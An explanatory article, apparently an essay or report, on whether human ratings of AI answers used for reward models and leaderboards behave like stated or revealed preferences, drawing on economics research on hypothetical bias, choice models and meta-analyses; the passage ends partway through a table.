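# Do human ratings of AI outputs predict what people choose and rely on? Stated and revealed preference

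## What are stated and revealed preferences, and which kind is a rating of an AI answer?

A crowd worker paid by the hour reads a question that a stranger asked an AI system about how to get a landlord to return a deposit. She marks answer A as better than answer B and moves on to the next pair. She has no deposit to recover herself. If answer B would have worked and answer A would only have annoyed the landlord, she never finds out, and her pay is the same.

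AI developers and researchers collect judgements like hers in large numbers. Developers use them to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score well on that prediction. Leaderboard operators turn similar votes into one score per assistant and rank the assistants by score.

Both uses treat the mark for answer A as evidence of what people want. Economists and market researchers had to decide much earlier how far to trust such evidence about hats, paper towels and train journeys, and they sort it into two kinds. A person expresses a stated preference in a survey or a hypothetical task, with nothing at stake. An observer infers a revealed preference from a choice whose consequences the chooser bears, such as buying a roll of paper towels, which leaves the buyer with less money and with the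 towels they chose.

### Where the two ideas came from

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left her better off. The historian of economics Wade Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes the original aim as a theory of the consumer that made no use of mental states such as utility. The theory relied on what people chose, not what they said about their tastes. It required those choices to be consistent, so a person who takes A when she could have had B should not take B on another day when A is still on offer.

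Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, trace the method of asking people about their preferences to a 1931 talk by the psychologist Leon Thurstone. He proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes they would need with six hats to be as satisfied as they would be with eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. The leading economists Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected at the talk that answers given outside a market could not predict behaviour inside one, and most economists agreed with them for about forty years.

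Surveys came back into use through marketing and transport research, because nobody can observe purchases of a product that does not exist yet. Existing sales are also hard to interpret, because the attributes of real products tend to go together. Fast cars are mostly expensive, for example, so sales figures cannot separate the appeal of speed from the appeal of the brand. A survey can ask about a cheap fast car that nobody sells. But Ben-Akiva and his co-authors warn that people may not behave in a shop the way a survey suggests. The difference between a hypothetical choice and the same choice made for real is called hypothetical bias, and researchers have measured it for decades.

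### How a conjoint task works

The standard survey tool is conjoint analysis, which infers the weight of each product attribute from choices among hypothetical products. Early versions asked people to rank attributes by importance and to rate the levels of each. Ben-Akiva and colleagues report that this helped firms to sort and target buyers but did not reliably predict demand. In 1983 Jordan Louviere, David Hensher and George Woodworth introduced versions that copied the act of shopping instead: here is a menu, pick one. (Louviere later came to dislike the name. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, argue that the older conjoint methods had no theory of how people choose, while the menu tasks do.)

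Paper towels are a stock example. The figures here are invented.

| | Roll A | Roll B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $2.40 | $2.00 |
| Sheets | 80 | 80 |
| Strength when wet | High | Low |

A respondent who picks roll A has shown only that, in this survey, she treats the extra strength as worth at least 40 cents. So the survey repeats the question at other prices. Suppose 73% of respondents choose the strong roll when it costs 40 cents more, 50% when it costs 80 cents more, and 27% when it costs $1.20 more. The even split at 80 cents means that the group as a whole values wet strength at about that amount, which is called its willingness to pay. A real study also varies the number of sheets, the brand and the absorbency, in combinations that let the analyst estimate the effect of each separately.

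The analyst in such a survey infers how much strength matters to people from their choices rather than from their own reports. Economists still classify the result as stated preference because nobody buys or receives the towels.

### One formula for towels and for chatbots

With many attributes the analyst needs a model of choice, and the usual one is the random utility model, which Louviere and colleagues credit to a 1927 paper by Thurstone. It splits the value of an option to a person into two parts:

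U = V + ε

V is the part of U the analyst can explain, typically the sum of each attribute multiplied by its taste weight. The error term ε covers everything else, including attributes missing from the list, passing moods and mistakes. The person picks A when U for A is larger than U for B. Because the analyst cannot see ε, the model can only give the probability that the person picks A.

What that probability looks like depends on the assumed shape of the errors. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which made the sums very hard with more than two options. The economist Daniel McFadden used the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic curve, and the result is the logit:

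P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

Equal values give 50%. A lead of 1 for option A gives 73%, and a deficit of 1 gives 27%, which are the shares in the towel example. The strong roll's lead therefore fell from +1 to −1 as its premium rose from 40 cents to $1.20. That is a loss of 2 over 80 cents, so each dollar of price has a weight of −2.5. High strength must have a weight of +2 to give a lead of +1 at a premium of 40 cents. Dividing 2 by 2.5 values high strength at 80 cents, the same as before.

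The model works equally well on choices people actually made. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls using it in 1971 on travel in Pittsburgh. He then looked for a harder test, which was to forecast how many people would ride BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, before it opened.

AI researchers arrived at the same equation by another road. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in 1952, which suits contests between players whose ability is fixed while any single game can go either way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it as the standard basis for a reward model. Each item has a strength p, and

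P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Write each strength as p = exp(r), divide top and bottom by exp(r_A), and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logit with r in place of V, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as a logit. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the choice of model to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who justified it with a rule from mathematical psychology that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its utility.

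The score is computed differently in each case. In the towel survey, V is a sum of a few weights. In a reward model, a neural network computes r from the prompt and the answer, and on a leaderboard each assistant has a single r for all its answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, also used the logit to compare models with one r per model. They brought back 530 people who had rated AI answers two years earlier and showed each of them replies from four models to the same prompt. The odds of picking the model fine-tuned on a participant's own earlier ratings were 1.46 times the odds of picking the unmodified one. That corresponds to a difference in r of about 0.38, or a 59% chance of being picked when those two are the only options.

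An analyst can fit a logit to purchases, survey answers or chess results, so calling the fitted number a utility or a reward does not make it a revealed preference. The gap between two options' fitted scores depends partly on people's tastes and partly on how consistently they choose, which economists call scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that when raters disagree with each other, the fit combines their judgments into one score that depends on who did the rating and how the researchers sampled the pairs.

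### Three levels, and a tangle of names

Evidence about what people want from AI comes at three levels. The most general is a stated priority. In late 2023, about 1,500 people filled in a survey for PRISM, the dataset behind the later experiment, and marked from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The second level is a rating. The same people typed a prompt, saw answers from up to four models and scored each one on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The third level is a choice with consequences, or an act of reliance, such as paying for one assistant and cancelling another, changing a diagnosis to match an AI system's advice, or sending the letter to the landlord.

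*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the first two levels in the PRISM data, calling the priorities "stated" and the ratings "revealed". The ratings are closer to behaviour than the priorities are, because people score actual answers and the weights are inferred from those scores. But the towel survey also has both features. Louviere and colleagues keep "revealed" for behaviour in real markets, so an economist of that school would call PRISM's ratings stated preferences, like the priorities.

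Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) use "revealed" even more loosely in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, generate 16 e-mail scenarios that varied in urgency, effort, sender and type. Each of 50 participants then saw 15 pairs of scenarios and said in which of the two they would rather have an AI draft the e-mail. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 750 choices and described the result as revealed preference and as behaviour, although no AI drafted anything for the participants. The design is close to a textbook conjoint study, so the gap the paper emphasizes between what people say and what they do is a gap between two kinds of stated preference.

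*First Impressions* (2026) treats a judgement about particular AI output as a stated preference, whereas Chen and colleagues treat it as revealed. Participants who were weighing up products ranked the AI summary, the user reviews and the product description by how much each had helped them. The study labels those rankings "stated" and compares them with how much people actually relied on each source.

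Economists don't always keep to their own rule either. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had people choose between lotteries and also write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They call the choices revealed and the instructions stated. Yet both could affect a participant's bonus, because the bonus could depend on the agent's decisions, whether the agent worked from the earlier choices or from the written instructions. In a footnote they also apply "revealed" to the e-mail study, while noting that its participants were not paid for their choices. It is therefore safer to check what participants stood to gain or lose than to rely on the word "revealed".

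Stated preferences can also be expressed in dollars. Kirk and colleagues asked participants for the most they would pay per week for each model, up to $10, using a procedure that economists designed to encourage honest bids. A random draw sets the price, and the bidder buys at that price if her bid is at least as high. Bidding less than her true maximum therefore doesn't lower the price, but it can make her miss a purchase she would have wanted. In this experiment, though, the purchase was hypothetical, so the bids are stated preferences.

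The strongest argument against classing ratings as stated preferences is that a rater, unlike a towel respondent, has the real product in front of her. Reading a joke or a poem is most of the use anyone will make of it, so she rates it after using it. That argument seems right for jokes, but it fails for the landlord letter, medical advice and code, whose worth becomes clear only when somebody acts on them. A few rating tasks also have a small consequence for the rater. In the original PRISM study, the model with the highest score stayed on for the rest of the conversation, so a careless score could leave the rater with a worse model for a few turns.

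Some researchers use judgements people have already made instead of asking for new ones. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) assembles 317 million such judgements, which it describes as "found" rather than "elicited", from people such as editors, juries and voters. An editor who accepts a story has to publish it, so that judgement belongs at the third level. But a reader who votes for a story online risks nothing, so the vote is a rating like any other.

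### Who does the rating

Someone who rates an answer can have a stake in the answer, if she needs it to be good, and a stake in the rating, if her verdict changes what she gets. For a shopper the two coincide, because she gets the roll she picks, but for people who rate AI output they are usually separate.

People paid to rate answers to strangers' prompts generally have no stake in whether an answer is correct, and they have to guess what the stranger wanted. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) recruited 106 participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and paid them $12 an hour. An hourly wage rewards time and attention, and attention checks can enforce a minimum of both, but the wage does not rise when the preferred answer turns out to be correct.

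A visitor to a public leaderboard votes on answers to her own prompt, so she at least knows what she meant by it. She may need the answer, or she may be testing the models with a riddle. Either way, she sees both answers before she votes and can use the one she votes against. Kirk and colleagues' participants fall between the paid rater and the visitor, because they wrote their own prompts but earned £12 an hour and followed instructions, for example to raise something controversial.

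Among raters, the user who clicks a thumbs-up during real work has the most at stake in the answer. But her click comes after the answer has arrived and does nothing to improve it. Her work depends on what she does next: she pastes the text into her report, rewrites it, or gives up and asks a colleague. She does one of these whether or not she rates the answer.

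## How large is the gap between hypothetical and real choices for ordinary goods?

Researchers measure hypothetical bias by asking people to value the same good in the same way, with and without real payment. One group might state the most they would pay for a pint of strawberries, while another bids in an auction whose winners pay for the fruit and receive it. If the first group averages $3 and the second $2, the ratio of hypothetical to real value is 1.5, so the survey answers were 50% too high.

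Real bids work as a benchmark only if people have a reason to bid what the good is worth to them. Many researchers therefore use a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This removes the reason to bid low, as does the random price draw in PRISM-X. In a conjoint study, researchers can announce that they will carry out one of each participant's choices, picked at random, so any choice might cost money.

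*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1987 study of strawberries that found survey answers consistent with actual purchases. Two economists later reexamined the data and found that hypothetical values were 58% higher than actual ones on average. Meta-analyses, which pool many such comparisons, are a better guide than a single experiment, although they disagree too.

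### Why the mean and the median disagree

Murphy and his co-authors found 59 studies that reported both a hypothetical and a real value. They kept the 28 that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same method for both values, which gave 83 comparisons. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people overstated what they would pay by about a third. The mean ratio was 2.60.

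A few extreme results explain the difference between the mean and the median. The ten largest ratios average 10.3, with a maximum of 25.08, while the other 73 average 1.54. Those ten account for nearly half the sum of all 83 ratios. Low ratios can't offset them, because a ratio can't fall below zero and the smallest here was 0.76. The median therefore describes an ordinary study better. But in about one comparison in eight the hypothetical value was badly wrong, and Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that would let a researcher predict which ones.

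The median of 1.35 may be low for two reasons. One 1988 study, which found little bias, supplied 17 of the 83 comparisons. When the team averaged similar results within each study, the median rose to 1.50 and the mean to 3.26. At least 15 of the 83 comparisons also came from surveys that had already applied some correction for the bias.

Extreme values can also produce spurious findings. John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 studies in 2001 and found that hypothetical values overstated real ones by a factor of about three, and that people exaggerated more when naming the compensation they would accept than when naming a price they would pay. In an earlier version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues traced this second result to two ratios, 28.20 and 25.79, from a single study. That study used an open question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones, so its ratios mix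 the effect of payment with the effect of switching methods. Without those two ratios, the difference between paying and accepting was no longer statistically significant. People still overstated less for private goods than for public goods such as a clean river, as List and Gallet had found.

A larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, covers 462 observations from 87 studies that used contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people directly what a good is worth to them. It finds that hypothetical values are twice as high as real ones. An expert panel for NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, had earlier suggested dividing hypothetical values by two as a rule of thumb.

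The gap seems to grow only slightly with the sum involved. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) sorted goods by what people really paid, and the overstatement grew by only about 0.02% for each extra dollar. The gap grows more when values are sorted by what people said they would pay. In the basic model that Murphy and his co-authors fitted, a stated value of $7.18 goes with a real one of $3.89, a ratio of 1.84, while a stated value of $26.55 goes with $10.24, a ratio of 2.59. Sorting by real payments is safer because picking out high stated values also picks out the cases in which people exaggerated, which accounts for part of the increase in Murphy's model.

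### Consumer goods, and whether conjoint does better

Schmidt and Bijmolt excluded public goods, so their meta-analysis is the closest of these to the market for a chatbot subscription. They pooled 115 comparisons from 77 studies, with about 24,000 hypothetical and 21,000 real observations. On average, people overstated their willingness to pay by 21%, though they understated it in 16 comparisons.

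Schmidt and Bijmolt reduced the influence of extreme results by averaging the logarithms of the ratios and excluding two comparisons with ratios of about eight and nine. But their published figures are inconsistent. They define their measure as the natural logarithm of the ratio, which would be 2.21 for one of the excluded comparisons ($109 stated against $12 paid). They report 0.958, which is the base-10 logarithm, and the figure for the other excluded comparison has the same problem. If the error affects only the check for outliers, the average overstatement of 21% is still correct. If the whole analysis used base-10 logarithms, the average would be about 54%.

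Schmidt and Bijmolt found that direct questions such as "What would you pay?" overstate willingness to pay by less than indirect methods such as conjoint analysis do. For everyday goods, their model predicts an overstatement of 9% with direct questions and 19% with indirect methods. For specialty goods, which buyers put a lot of effort into finding and comparing, it predicts 28% and 40%. One pricing textbook calls the results of direct questioning useless at best, and many marketing researchers expected conjoint analysis to do better because choosing from a menu, unlike naming a price, resembles shopping.

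This seems to contradict Murphy and his co-authors, who found less bias with choice-based methods, but the two teams classified methods differently. Murphy's team counted "Would you buy this for $20, yes or no?" as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question. Only 30 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 comparisons used an indirect method, so the exact size of the difference between direct and indirect methods is uncertain. Still, these results give little support to the belief that conjoint gives a more accurate price.

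### Stated values can track real ones and still be too high

Murphy and his co-authors also cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Richard Carson and colleagues, which they say found a correlation of 0.89 between hypothetical and market behaviour. That number is probably a ratio, because the web appendix to *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* reports that Carson's team found stated values 11% *below* real ones on average, which is a ratio of 0.89. Carson's team also used a different benchmark. They compared survey answers with values that economists had inferred from behaviour, such as what people spend on travelling to a park, and those inferences have large errors of their own.

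Stated values can correlate perfectly with real ones even when they are all too high. Suppose people really pay $1, $2, $5 and $10 for four goods, but say in a survey that they would pay $2, $4, $10 and $20. The correlation is 1 because the stated values rise in proportion to the real ones, but the ratio of stated to real value is 2 for every good.

In the basic model of Murphy and colleagues, the logarithm of the hypothetical value alone accounts for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the real value, although the mean ratio of hypothetical to real value is 2.60. The fit is less impressive given that real values run from 7 cents to $95.50, because survey respondents can easily tell a cheap good from an expensive one. Telling two similar goods apart is harder, and is closer to what a rater does when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

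### How often choice experiments go wrong, and in which direction

Much of the evidence so far comes from questions about a single good. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed tests of tasks where people choose from a menu, like the paper towel survey. Nearly twice as many studies found appreciable bias as found negligible bias, and the results depended heavily on the field.

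| Field | Studies | Result | Usual benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Mixed | Real donations, mostly from money the researchers provided |
| Consumer goods | 18 | 11 found strong evidence of bias | A purchase drawn at random from the participant's choices |
| Health | 10 | 7 found little or no bias | Actual decisions by patients, doctors or health authorities |
| Transport | 14 | All but 2 found bias | Toll-road use, GPS tracking, travel surveys and laboratory tasks |

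The direction of the gap also varies. People mostly overstate what they would pay for a product or a good cause, but in transport they often understate what they would pay to save time. On a toll road in San Diego, drivers' actual behaviour implied a much higher value of time than surveys did. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, the two versions differed only in whether the wait and the money were real. The hypothetical value of avoiding the wait was 70% of the real one. In another experiment, participants offered more to avoid eating an unpleasant food when they might actually have to eat it.

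These cases suggest that people overstate what they would pay to get something they like and understate what they would pay to avoid something they dislike, although a few transport studies found overstatement. In a companion paper, Haghani and colleagues define hypothetical bias as a deviation in either direction.

Haghani and colleagues suggest that hypothetical choices predict actual ones well in health studies because people take a question about their own treatment more seriously than one about pasta, but this is a guess. Another possible explanation is that all ten studies compared the hypothetical and actual choices of the same people, who may have wanted to appear consistent. The meta-analyses conflict on whether this matters. Murphy's team found less bias when the same people answered both ways, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found more. The health surveys were also better at predicting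 who would accept a treatment than who would turn it down.

The most common benchmark for hypothetical choices, used in 39 studies, was another experiment in which some choices had real consequences. Only 7 studies used behaviour that the researchers had observed without influencing it. The measured gap is therefore mostly between survey answers and choices in a laboratory with modest stakes. The gap between survey answers and purchases in a shop could be different.

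### Forecasts against a real market and a real vote

A few studies have compared forecasts from choice experiments with what people later did. Wlömert and Eggers (2016), summarized in the Haghani review, ran choice experiments about a new music streaming service and checked what the same people had done five months after its launch. The choices predicted behaviour better when they could have real consequences for the participants. Araña and León (2013), also in the review, used a choice experiment on companies' social responsibility to forecast market shares. The forecasts were very accurate at first, but the real shares later moved in ways that the survey data could not reproduce. The review connects this with the fact that buyers learn and adjust, while a survey records one moment.

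A survey can accurately forecast a product's market share and still be wrong about why people buy it, as Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) point out in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. To check the reasons, a researcher has to know everything the real buyers knew about each option, which is impossible in most markets.

Switzerland was an exception. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities put each immigrant's citizenship application to a secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet describing the applicant's sex, age, country of origin, education, years in Switzerland, language skills and integration. The researchers used thousands of these votes to estimate how much each attribute changed an applicant's chance of rejection.

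In 2014 they recruited 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities and showed them invented applicants with the same seven attributes, in the same order as on the leaflets. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five formats:

- a paragraph about one applicant
- paragraphs about two applicants
- a table describing one applicant
- a table with two applicants side by side, each of whom the respondent could accept or reject
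- the same paired table, but with an instruction to choose one of the two

The main analysis covered respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the real referendums.

Origin had the largest effect on the real votes. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points, and sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference. Survey respondents had an obvious motive to hide prejudice from the researchers, yet the survey estimates were close to the real effects. The paired table without a forced choice was the most accurate format, with estimates on average within 2 percentage points of the real effects. The single paragraph was less accurate, even though it looked much more like the leaflet.

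The 2-point average error may overstate the survey's accuracy, because most of the real effects were close to zero and a survey that also finds nothing there will have a small average error. The large penalty for origin is a more demanding test. A ballot also differs from a purchase, because the voter spends no money and the applicant bears most of the consequences. Hainmueller and colleagues showed that people gave each attribute a similar weight in private voting and in a survey, but did not test whether people would behave the same way with their own money at risk.

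### Level, order and weights

Researchers can use a survey to predict three things: how much people value an option (the level), which of several options they prefer (the order), and how much each attribute counts (the weights). A survey can get the level wrong and still get the order and weights right.

The paper towels from the conjoint example show how. Add the option of buying nothing, with a value of 0, and let c stand for the appeal of having any roll at all:

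V = c + 2 × (high strength) − 2.5 × (price in dollars)

Suppose c is 4 when people spend their own money. A roll is worth buying until V falls to 0, so people will pay up to $2.40 for the strong roll and $1.60 for the weak one. Now suppose c rises to 5 in a survey, because respondents don't have to pay. They then say they would pay up to $2.80 and $2.00. At a price of $2.40, 73% say they would buy the strong roll rather than nothing, while 50% would buy it in a shop. In both the survey and the shop, people prefer the strong roll and value it at 80 cents more than the weak one.

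Lusk and Schroeder found this pattern with beef steaks in 2004, according to Haghani and colleagues. Hypothetical choices greatly overstated how many people would buy a steak and what they would pay for it in total, but showed no significant bias in what they would pay for a better attribute. A study of salmon found the same result. The level is thus the weakest of the three predictions, and it is what people's hypothetical weekly bids for AI models in PRISM-X predict.

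Choices in surveys tend to be less noisy than choices in markets, so predicted shares also need a correction for scale. This difference in scale is one of the few findings on which all the fields in the Haghani review largely agree. Halving c and both weights leaves strength worth 80 cents and the strong roll in first place, but lowers a predicted share of 73% to 62%. An analyst can therefore get the relative weights right and still overestimate the favourite's share.

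For reward models and leaderboards, the order in which raters rank outputs matters most. If raters overrated every output by the same proportion, the order would not change, so a twofold gap between what people say they would pay for strawberries and what they do pay is no evidence that a leaderboard is wrong. Overrating some outputs more than others is a bigger problem because it can change the order. In one pair of experiments, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. Someone who values the voucher at $10 and the campaign at $8 would wrongly rank the campaign first if she overstated the campaign's value as $12 but stated the voucher's accurately.

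The weight people give to a product's attributes can also shift between hypothetical and real choices. Aoki and colleagues studied how information about food additives affects choices in a hypothetical survey and in an experiment where participants had to buy and eat the food. Information about health risks had more influence in the survey, while information about taste had more influence in the experiment.

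## Why does the gap arise, and which causes apply to ratings of AI answers?

Researchers have proposed many causes of hypothetical bias but disagree on which matter most. Haghani and colleagues collect these explanations in a companion to their review of the evidence. Some concern money, which is seldom involved when someone compares two AI answers. Others concern effort, honesty or knowledge, and could distort ratings of AI answers as easily as consumer surveys. For reward models and leaderboards, a cause matters most if it favours some answers over others, because that can change how the answers rank.

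### No budget

A survey respondent who says she would pay $30 for a steak doesn't have to give up anything else, so she may forget what else she would do with the money. This is a common explanation for stated prices that are too high. Most rating tasks don't involve a price, so raters cannot overstate one.

For the same reason, nobody can convert the median ratio of 1.35 from price studies into an error rate for ratings. The number of ranking errors depends on how the overstatement varies from one option to the next, which an average ratio doesn't measure. If people overstate every value by the same proportion, the order of answers stays the same. But suppose two answers are worth $10 and $8 to a user, and she names $8 for the first and $10 for the second. The ratios of stated to actual value are 0.8 and 1.25, which average about 1.03. A price study would find almost no bias, even though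 her prices put the answers in the wrong order.

Users do have limited time, however, and reading and checking a long answer takes up some of it. A rater on an hourly wage is paid for that time. Ratings should therefore favour long, thorough answers more than users' behaviour does. This error could change which answers rank higher, because it helps only long answers.

### The wish to look good

Survey respondents sometimes pick the option that makes them look generous or responsible to the researcher. Haghani and colleagues expect this mainly when a choice has a moral side, as with conservation or public health. Some people also enjoy feeling that they have supported a good cause, and a survey lets them feel this without giving anything up.

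For AI answers, the effect should depend on the prompt. Preferring one explanation of a spreadsheet formula to another doesn't make a rater look better. But a rater comparing two answers about a quarrel with a spouse may rate the balanced one higher, even though in her own quarrel she would use the one that took her side. The Swiss citizenship survey was accurate on a subject where people had prejudice to hide, which suggests that this cause can be weaker than it sounds.

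### Unfamiliar goods

People may have no settled preference to report. For example, someone who has never ridden in a self-driving car has to imagine what a ride would be worth to her. People are also bad at predicting what they will want in a different state of mind, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap.

Two meta-analyses give this explanation some support. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that adding these two variables greatly improved models built only on economic theory. Little, Broadbent and Berrens gathered 225 comparisons from 96 studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*. The original researchers had reported a significant gap in about 60% of the comparisons. Such a gap was 44 percentage points less likely when the experimenters assigned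 the value themselves, for example by telling participants that a token was worth $5, so that participants did not have to work out their own preferences. Only about 14 of the comparisons were of this kind.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings of AI answers also record no settled preference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant on ratings.) In the PRISM data, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

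Some of this may have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side, so a greeting could lose points because a better one appeared beside it. Unstable scores mostly add noise, which lowers the scale of the ratings without favouring either answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the instability also biases ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But part of the link between consistency and higher scores could be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to differ from herself by 15 points, so harsh raters will tend to look consistent.

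### Little effort

People take shortcuts when their answers have no consequences. Haghani and colleagues mention respondents who keep choosing "none of these", agree with whatever the survey proposes, or give answers close to the first number they see.

When raters take shortcuts, the effect on ratings depends on which shortcut they take. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with a mistake in it. If a quarter of all raters click at random, the short answer still wins with 57.5% of the votes. If that quarter always picks the longer answer, the short answer's share falls to 45% and it loses.

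Collecting more ratings averages out random clicks but not a shortcut that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shared working conditions could also push raters' errors in the same direction, since many raters are crowd workers or contractors inside a managed production system. A thousand such ratings would then carry less information than a thousand independent ones. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test and does not measure the effect.

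Low effort probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent scores persist among raters who pass attention checks. Real choices can be careless too. Carson and Groves point out in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011) that people often put less time into a purchase than into a survey about it. Likewise, a paid rater who reads both answers to the end may be more careful than a user who skims one on her phone.

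### Does the rater think the rating matters?

The economists Carson and Groves object to the word "hypothetical". They call a survey question consequential if the respondent thinks her answer might influence a decision and cares about the outcome. She then has a reason to choose one answer over another, so economists can interpret her answer as they would any other behaviour. If either condition fails, every answer serves her equally well, and economic theory cannot predict which one she will give.

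Even a small chance that an answer will affect the outcome can change how people respond. Carson and Groves describe an experiment in which people voted on a public good, knowing the probability that the vote would be binding. The share voting yes was the same at every probability above zero. When the probability was zero, the results overstated support.

Carson and Groves therefore dismiss most experiments on hypothetical bias as irrelevant to real surveys. The experiments compare purchases with answers to a question that participants know will have no effect. But a government that pays for a survey about a new park will probably use the results.

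People can still have reason to answer a consequential question dishonestly. Someone who wants a new product to reach the shops has an incentive to say she would buy it, because she can decide later whether to. Someone who already buys a product has an incentive to act as if its price bothers her, in the hope that it will be lowered. Carson and Groves say that surveys tend to err in both directions.

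Little and colleagues tested part of the theory, which predicts that people answer honestly in a referendum on a public good if a yes vote commits everyone to paying. A gap was 31 percentage points less likely for referendum questions about public goods than for yes-or-no questions about private ones. But the reduction was about as large for open questions about public goods, where, under the theory, people have reasons to misstate their values. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

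The set-up of a rating task gives only hints about whether people believe their ratings of AI answers are consequential. A visitor to a leaderboard can see that votes move a public ranking. If she also uses one of the ranked assistants, both conditions may hold, but she may simply be curious to see two answers. A paid rater may know that her ratings will help train a system, but she may doubt that one more rating will change anything, or never expect to use the system.

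A paid rater has a reason to care whether the client accepts her work, since her pay can depend on it. If the client checks her ratings against written instructions or other raters' ratings, she does best by guessing the expected rating. This incentive gives her no reason to report which answer she would want for herself.

If raters believe that nothing depends on their ratings, the laboratory experiments that Carson and Groves dismiss are a good guide to AI ratings. Some raters who do expect to have influence may answer strategically. For example, a fan who recognizes her favourite model by its style can vote for it regardless of what it wrote. Strategic answering seems a smaller danger for training data than for public leaderboards, because most paid raters have no favourite to promote and no price to bring down.

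### What only use reveals

Believing that a rating matters gives a rater a reason to be honest and careful, but it doesn't help her know whether the answer is correct. In the paper towel survey, the researcher writes "strength when wet: high" and the respondent takes it as given. An AI answer has no such label for accuracy, so the rater has to judge it herself, which she often can't do for the landlord letter or a piece of code.

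A person who rates answers to strangers' prompts doesn't go on to use them, so she can't learn from experience how good they were before she chooses again. Making her pay for the answer she picks would not solve this by itself. A shopper who buys an unfamiliar towel with her own money doesn't know how strong it is either, but she finds out when she mops up a spill, and her second purchase reflects what she learned.

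Raters and users can appear to have different tastes even when they don't. Suppose both give accuracy a weight of 1.0, but raters notice only half of any difference in accuracy between two answers. An analyst who knows the true accuracy and fits a logit to the ratings will estimate a weight of about 0.5. If raters also treat length or a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, the analyst will overestimate how much they value those features for their own sake.

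### Noisier choices or different tastes?

Random clicks and passing moods add noise to ratings, which lowers what choice models call the scale. A missing time budget or hidden errors change the taste weights, meaning how much each quality of an answer counts towards its rating. Transport and marketing researchers have a formal test to distinguish a change in scale from a change in weights.

The test grew out of attempts to combine surveys with records of behaviour. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed a method that allows for both bias and random error in the survey answers. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, then warned marketing researchers that a weight from a logit is a taste weight multiplied by the scale. An analyst cannot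 separate the two using one set of choices, but with two sets can test whether a single multiplier turns one list of weights into the other.

Suppose answer A is one unit longer than answer B but one unit less accurate. A's lead over B is the weight on length minus the weight on accuracy, and the logit model converts that lead into A's share of choices.

| | Weight on length | Weight on accuracy | A's lead | A's share |
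|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 57% |
| Behaviour, same tastes, less noise | 1.6 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 65% |
| Behaviour, different tastes | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 31% |

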